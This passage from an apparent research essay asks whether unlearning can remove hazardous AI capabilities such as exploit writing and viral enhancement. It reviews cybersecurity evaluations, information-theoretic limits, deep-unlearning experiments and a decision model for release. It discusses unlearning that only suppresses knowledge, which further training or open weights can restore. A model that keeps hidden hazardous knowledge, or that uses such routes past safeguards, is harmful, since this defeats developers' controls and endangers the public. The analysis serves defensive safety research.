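A much larger model provides some evidence of this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) describe a new general-purpose model from Anthropic that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at patching flaws.

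The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. General improvement can cause abrupt jumps like this when a task has many steps, as in the five-step example, though these figures don't prove that it caused this one.

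Some of the flaws also show why removing particular texts would not have been enough. Mythos Preview found a way to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Nobody had written about the bug, so developers had no descriptions of it to filter out. It involves how computers acknowledge received data, a list kept in memory, and a subtraction whose result is too large for the space allotted to it, all of which are ordinary topics in computer science.

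A user can give a model the facts about known software flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave a model a list of 100 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. They then asked it to write an exploit for each of those, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. A model without any knowledge of published vulnerabilities might do nearly as well if given the same list.

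These tests require the model to act, so multiple-choice questions can't replace them. The UK's AI Security Institute also used such tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It ran multi-step simulated attacks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text, and found a significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine pieces of an exploit into a complete attack worried them most.

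The observation supports the view that exploit skill can develop from general ability without training aimed at it. If so, removing texts about hacking from a strong programming model's training data probably would not eliminate the skill. The observation also suggests that the skill would be hard to remove without weakening the model's ability to patch, since the two overlap so much.

However, a month before the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. So at least one model had much of the defensive skill with little of the offensive one. Exploitation might need something extra that a developer could remove, or it might just be harder. If fixing a flaw takes two steps and exploiting it takes five, a model that gets each step right half the time will fix 25% of flaws and exploit about 3%, even if all the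 steps draw on the same abilities.

Mythos Preview wasn't explicitly trained to hack, but its training data probably included exploit code and detailed accounts of past attacks, since the public web is full of both. General improvements may have helped the model make better use of that material. Carlini and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained without such texts, and they don't report any attempt to unlearn the skill. Their account also covers only software, so we can't infer from it whether knowledge of pathogens will become harder to separate from useful knowledge as models improve.

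Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without exploit code or accounts of attacks, and giving both the same programming, patching and exploitation tasks. The experiment would be expensive because the unfiltered model would have to be capable enough to exploit flaws fairly often. If the filtered model patched as well as the other but exploited far fewer flaws, some of the offensive skill would be separable. If it exploited just as many, filtering out those texts would not remove the skill. Researchers could then apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and repeat the tasks to measure how much programming ability it loses as its exploit rate falls.

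## What an estimate implies for whether unlearning is feasible

Inferring from a low entanglement score that unlearning will work, or from a high one that it can't, requires premises that the measurements don't establish. The same is true of concluding that the score is irrelevant because unlearning would fail whatever the score was, even if skill at writing exploits can grow out of ordinary programming ability.

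### From shared parts to impossibility

The general argument against unlearning dangerous capabilities goes like this:

1. A dangerous capability is made up of harmless knowledge and skills.
2. A model that keeps those parts can put them back together.
3. To prevent this, the developer has to remove some of the parts, and the model then loses the useful abilities that depend on them.

Barez and colleagues suggest that a model could unlearn certain chemical synthesis routes and then reconstruct them from the benign chemistry knowledge it kept. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem for large models in general. Neither group concludes that unlearning is useless. Barez and colleagues call it one component of a broader safety framework, and think it is better suited to removing specific data than to controlling capabilities.

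Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and the developer wants to remove only C. A model that still knows A and B could infer C again. Removing A or B would also remove something useful, and stopping the model from drawing inferences at all would ruin it. The developer could try to block only this inference, but training tends to favour simple rules over isolated exceptions, so the block might be easy to get around.

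This dilemma arises only if the kept knowledge really does imply the hazardous knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives a definition that makes the condition precise. Let $Y$ be the answer to a hazardous question, $w$ the trained weights and $U(w)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

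$$I(U(w);\, Y) = 0$$

In other words, if the answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. Now let $K$ be the knowledge that the developer wants to keep. If the unlearned model still contains all of $K$, its weights carry at least as much information about the answer as $K$ does:

$$I(U(w);\, Y) \geq I(K;\, Y)$$

Suppose a hazardous question has four equally likely answers, so knowing the right one is worth 2 bits. If the knowledge the developer wants to keep rules out two of the options, at least 1 bit will survive any unlearning that preserves that knowledge. If it rules out three, nothing can be removed. But if the answer is the result of an experiment that nothing else in the training data predicts, the lower limit on what survives is zero, and the developer could in principle remove the answer without losing anything else.

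Many findings about pathogens are probably close to that last case. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked many of them, with little loss of general ability. Exploit writing is much closer to the other extreme, and it may not have a clear standard for successful removal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without a particular subset of the data, and notes that a general capability such as detecting edges in images may have no such subset.

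The lower limit concerns what someone could deduce from the weights with unlimited effort, but some models lack the skill to make such deductions. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a named friend and enemy. The models recalled 97% of single facts, such as a person's birthday or the name of their friend, but almost never gave the birthday of a person's friend when the question left out the friend's name. When training included such combinations for some of the people, the best model correctly answered 78% of new questions about that group, but still only about 1% of those about people whose facts it had seen one at a time.

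Larger models can have the same weakness even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then has to give the birth year of one of the second three. Most of the models, with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, did no better than guessing. The largest standard models got about half the answers right, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

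Other models do combine scattered information. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model inferred that the unnamed city was Paris. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about invented chatbots to infer which of them had produced certain examples in its training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this.

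Karmim and colleagues' result also bears on the idea of blocking a single inference. Their models combined facts about some people and not others, so a model can have the skill in one area and lack it in another. But the models had to answer immediately. If a model can write down the friend's name first, it only has to recall two facts in turn, and at 97% accuracy for each it would get both right about 94% of the time. Current models routinely reason in writing before they answer, so a developer shouldn't rely on them failing to combine facts. Models may find it harder to work out which facts to combine. The question about the friend's birthday specifies both steps, but a model asked how to enhance a virus has to find the steps itself.

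The remaining premise concerns how much useful knowledge is lost in unlearning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured this loss for what they call deep unlearning, which succeeds only if nobody can deduce the target from the facts that remain. They trained models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. For example, their rules imply that a boy is a woman's child if her husband is his father.

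Deeply unlearning one relationship could require removing more than ten facts. Ten facts are only 1.4% of the total, so the logically necessary loss in this dataset is fairly small. The unlearning methods did much more damage. The researchers tested four methods on four models, and by the time a method had removed 80% of the necessary facts, the model had lost more than 20% of the others. Even the best combination, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, lost 23%. None of those other facts had to be removed, so a better method might avoid losing them.

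In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the extra facts more carefully. Their method, DUMIC, searches a model's knowledge for chains of facts that imply the target. It gives a fact more weight if the model is more confident of it, then picks the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it has found. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from knowing that Arthur is the father of each. Forgetting either fact about Arthur breaks that chain, so the model can keep the other.

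They applied this to 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. In the table, the first number in each cell shows how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains, with 1 meaning completely. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and all supporting facts | Targets and cheapest set |
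|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain term | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

Choosing the least damaging set greatly reduced the damage in three of the four rows, although in Gemma it also left many more chains intact. The nearby facts exclude everything in the chains, so the second number doesn't count the loss of the supporting facts that were deliberately removed, which might be the ones a vaccine developer needs. The method also worked less well on longer lists. In Qwen, the average score for breaking chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the chains. A whole hazardous field would have far more than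 200 targets.

So the argument is strong for skills whose parts are all in everyday use, and much weaker for findings that a model can't deduce. Even where it is strong, unlearning may have some value. Siddiqui and colleagues answer a similar objection, that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove, by saying that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract is worthwhile. An attacker with the weights, the data and unlimited resources might still succeed, but most attackers have none of these. For harmful answers that a model assembles from harmless parts, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as screening its outputs.

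### From a low score to success

A low entanglement score between viral enhancement and general virology predicts, at best, that unlearning viral enhancement will do little harm to the model's knowledge of general virology. The score doesn't measure whether unlearning will remove the hazardous knowledge or only make it harder to reach, so a developer can't conclude from it that unlearning will make the model safe to release.

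A very small model shows why these are separate questions. It stores the answer to a yes-or-no question in one weight, which is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and uses that weight for nothing else. Before unlearning, it gives the right answer with probability 0.993. Unlearning by setting the weight to zero lowers this probability to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69. Multiplying the weight by 0.01 instead lowers the probability to 0.51 and raises the loss to 0.67.

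Setting the weight to zero and shrinking it produce almost identical behavior, and neither lowers performance on the retain set. But setting it to zero removes the answer, while shrinking it only suppresses the answer, because the weight's sign still reveals it. The mutual information between the shrunken weight and the answer is still one full bit. An entanglement score would be equally low for both methods, since no benign knowledge depends on the weight.

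Further training often restores knowledge that an unlearned model seemed to have lost. This can happen even when unlearning did very little harm to the model's other abilities. In the GRAM experiments, MaxEnt kept general performance close to that of an ordinary model, yet Roland and colleagues concluded that it had taught the model to suppress its knowledge of the targeted subjects. A very small loss of useful knowledge may even be suspicious, since a method that barely changes a model might have left the hazardous knowledge in place.

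Removal is also difficult to confirm. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that current benchmarks often miss latent capabilities, and that nobody can rigorously certify that a capability is absent. A developer can show that particular attempts to recover the knowledge failed, but this is weaker evidence.

Suppression may still be enough if the developer controls the weights and can monitor how people use the model. It is much less useful for a model with published weights, because anyone can alter the model and bypass the safeguards around it. Siddiqui and colleagues think controlling the training data is the most robust defence for such models. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that developers will need content filters even if removal is exact, because a model could still use hazardous knowledge that someone puts in the prompt.

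### From a high score to failure

A developer who gets a high score might conclude that hazardous and useful knowledge can't be separated. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, come closest to proving something like this, for models that generate images. They treat each concept as a region of activation space, so the "horse" region is the set of activations that lead the model to draw a horse. Let $\omega$ be the share of the horse region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.

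Their theorem relates this overlap to three other quantities. After unlearning, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces a horse, and $\gamma$ is the average distance by which activations for other concepts have moved. The constant $L$ limits how fast the chance of drawing a horse can change as the activations move. Then

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\omega\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

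To bring the chance of a horse down from 1 to $\varepsilon$, unlearning must move the activations for horse prompts by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If other animals share part of the horse region, their activations move too. For example, with $L = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horse activations must move by at least 90. Activations for other concepts then move by at least 18 on average if the overlap is 0.2, and by at least 72 if it is 0.8.

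The researchers estimated the overlap from the original model alone, then tested 13 unlearning methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over five concepts, no method both blocked more than 90% of direct requests for the target and kept more than 80% of the model's success with closely related concepts. Damage to related concepts tended to rise with overlap. The model kept 32% of its success with related buildings after an aggressive method called STEREO removed castles (overlap 0.27), but only 2% of its success with related animals after STEREO removed dogs (overlap 0.89). Across five more concepts, the rank correlation between overlap and success with related concepts was negative under all four methods tested, ranging from −0.2 to −0.7.

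This is some of the better evidence that a score computed before unlearning can predict damage, but it is far from showing that unlearning is impossible. The theorem sets a minimum for how far the activations for other concepts move at each level of erasure. It doesn't show that this much movement would ruin those concepts. A developer could accept slightly less thorough erasure to reduce the movement, and the activations for a donkey might move a fair distance without spoiling the picture of the donkey.

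The proof also assumes that unlearning moves every activation in the horse region, including any from prompts for donkeys. Wang and colleagues checked this on six existing methods. A new method might distinguish horse activations from donkey activations at another layer and leave the donkey activations unchanged.

The overlap depends on the model and on how the researchers measure it. For castles, it was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, another image generator. In v1.4, it rose to 0.77 when they measured it at an earlier step of image generation. The ranking of concepts within a model was more stable than the values, so the score is better for comparing targets than for concluding that one can't be unlearned. The researchers tested only everyday objects and animals, not harmful concepts.

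Language models call for caution for a similar reason. Wybitul and colleagues found a fourfold difference in retain cost between models trained on the same texts, so a high score for one model can't show that the subjects are inseparable. HAMU's threshold can't show this either, because it rules out only a harmless next step at the requested speed.

A developer whose model has a high score can still try a narrower forget set, a different unlearning method, or different training for the next model. It would be more plausible that unlearning is infeasible if the damage stayed high under many methods and a model trained without the hazardous texts also did badly on the benign subject. Roland and colleagues suggest that even data filtering might then be ineffective because the trade-off would be too steep, but establishing that would take training runs as well as scores.

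### A worked decision

Suppose a company has a model that scores 65% on a test of hazardous virology, where guessing gives 25%. It would like to offer the model to the public, and it sets two conditions. The model has to lose at least 80% of its margin above guessing, which means scoring 33% or less, and its score has to stay that low after further training. Its accuracy on a test of ordinary virology may fall by at most 5 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

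The company has an entanglement score calibrated on earlier unlearning runs. The score predicts that unlearning will lower the model's performance on ordinary virology by 4 points, with a standard error of 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 63% chance that the true drop is within the 5-point limit. The score doesn't measure whether the removal will last. The company has to estimate that from the unlearning method's record, which suggests a 60% chance that it will.

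The company has three options. It can unlearn the hazardous knowledge, it can train its next model with a removable module for that knowledge, or it can keep the whole model and offer it only to vetted customers. It counts restricted access as zero and measures the other options against it:

- A public release that meets both conditions is worth 20.
- Unlearning and the tests that follow cost 1. Adding a removable module to the next training run costs 5.
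- If the removal doesn't last, the company's tests detect this 90% of the time, and it falls back on restricted access. If they miss it and the company releases the model, it loses 100.

Let $q$ be the chance that the retain cost is within the limit, $r$ the chance that the removal lasts, and $c$ the cost of the attempt. If the two chances are independent, the expected value of an attempt is

$$V = q\,\big[\,20\,r - 0.1 \times 100\,(1 - r)\,\big] - c$$

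For unlearning, $r = 0.6$, so the value is $8q - 1$, or about 4.0 when $q = 0.63$. The company thinks removal is more likely to last with a removable module, so it uses $r = 0.9$, which makes the value $17q - 5$. Small pilot models suggest a 60% chance that the module will keep the retain cost within the limit ($q = 0.6$), which gives a value of 5.2. The table shows how the choice changes with the estimates.

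| Predicted cost of unlearning | Chance that unlearning stays within the limit | Chance that a module does | Value of unlearning | Value of a module | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 91% | 60% | 6.3 | 5.2 | Unlearning |
| 4 points | 63% | 60% | 4.0 | 5.2 | Removable module |
| 10 points | 5% | 60% | −0.6 | 5.2 | Removable module |
| 10 points | 5% | 20% | −0.6 | −1.6 | Restricted access |

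A high predicted loss of useful knowledge is enough to rule out unlearning here, but the company should fall back on restricted access only if the pilot models also do badly. Without the pilots, the company couldn't tell the last two rows apart.

The choice also depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the standard error for the 4-point prediction were 1 instead of 3, the chance of staying within the limit would rise to 84%. Unlearning would then be worth 5.7, slightly more than the module, even though the prediction is the same. The company might therefore gain from spending a little on extra unlearning runs to calibrate the score.

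A low entanglement score can't make up for doubts about whether the removal will last. If the chance of it lasting were 30%, the bracket in the formula would be −1, and unlearning would have a negative expected value even if it were certain to do no collateral damage.

Publishing the weights would also change the decision, because the company could no longer withdraw the model or screen its answers. Suppose this doubles the loss from a mistaken release to 200. With a predicted drop of 1 point, unlearning is then worth 2.6 and the module 4.6, so the module becomes the better choice even in the first row.

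The table applies when the next training run is about to start and the company has to choose now. If the run could wait, the company could try unlearning first and train a model with a module only if it found a problem in testing. With a predicted loss of 4 points, this plan would be worth about 7.1, more than either option alone. With a predicted loss of 10 points and the better pilot results, it would be worth only 4.4, so the company should skip the trial and train the model with a module. An estimate is therefore most useful for ruling out trials that are very unlikely to work.

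The calculation probably understates the value of a module, because vetted customers could use the same model with the module switched on, as Shilov and colleagues propose for medical research and biosecurity. A GRAM model with four modules has sixteen possible configurations, and producing all of them by filtering would take sixteen training runs. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could have virology without offensive cybersecurity, whereas it would get both if the developer simply restricted access to the whole model.
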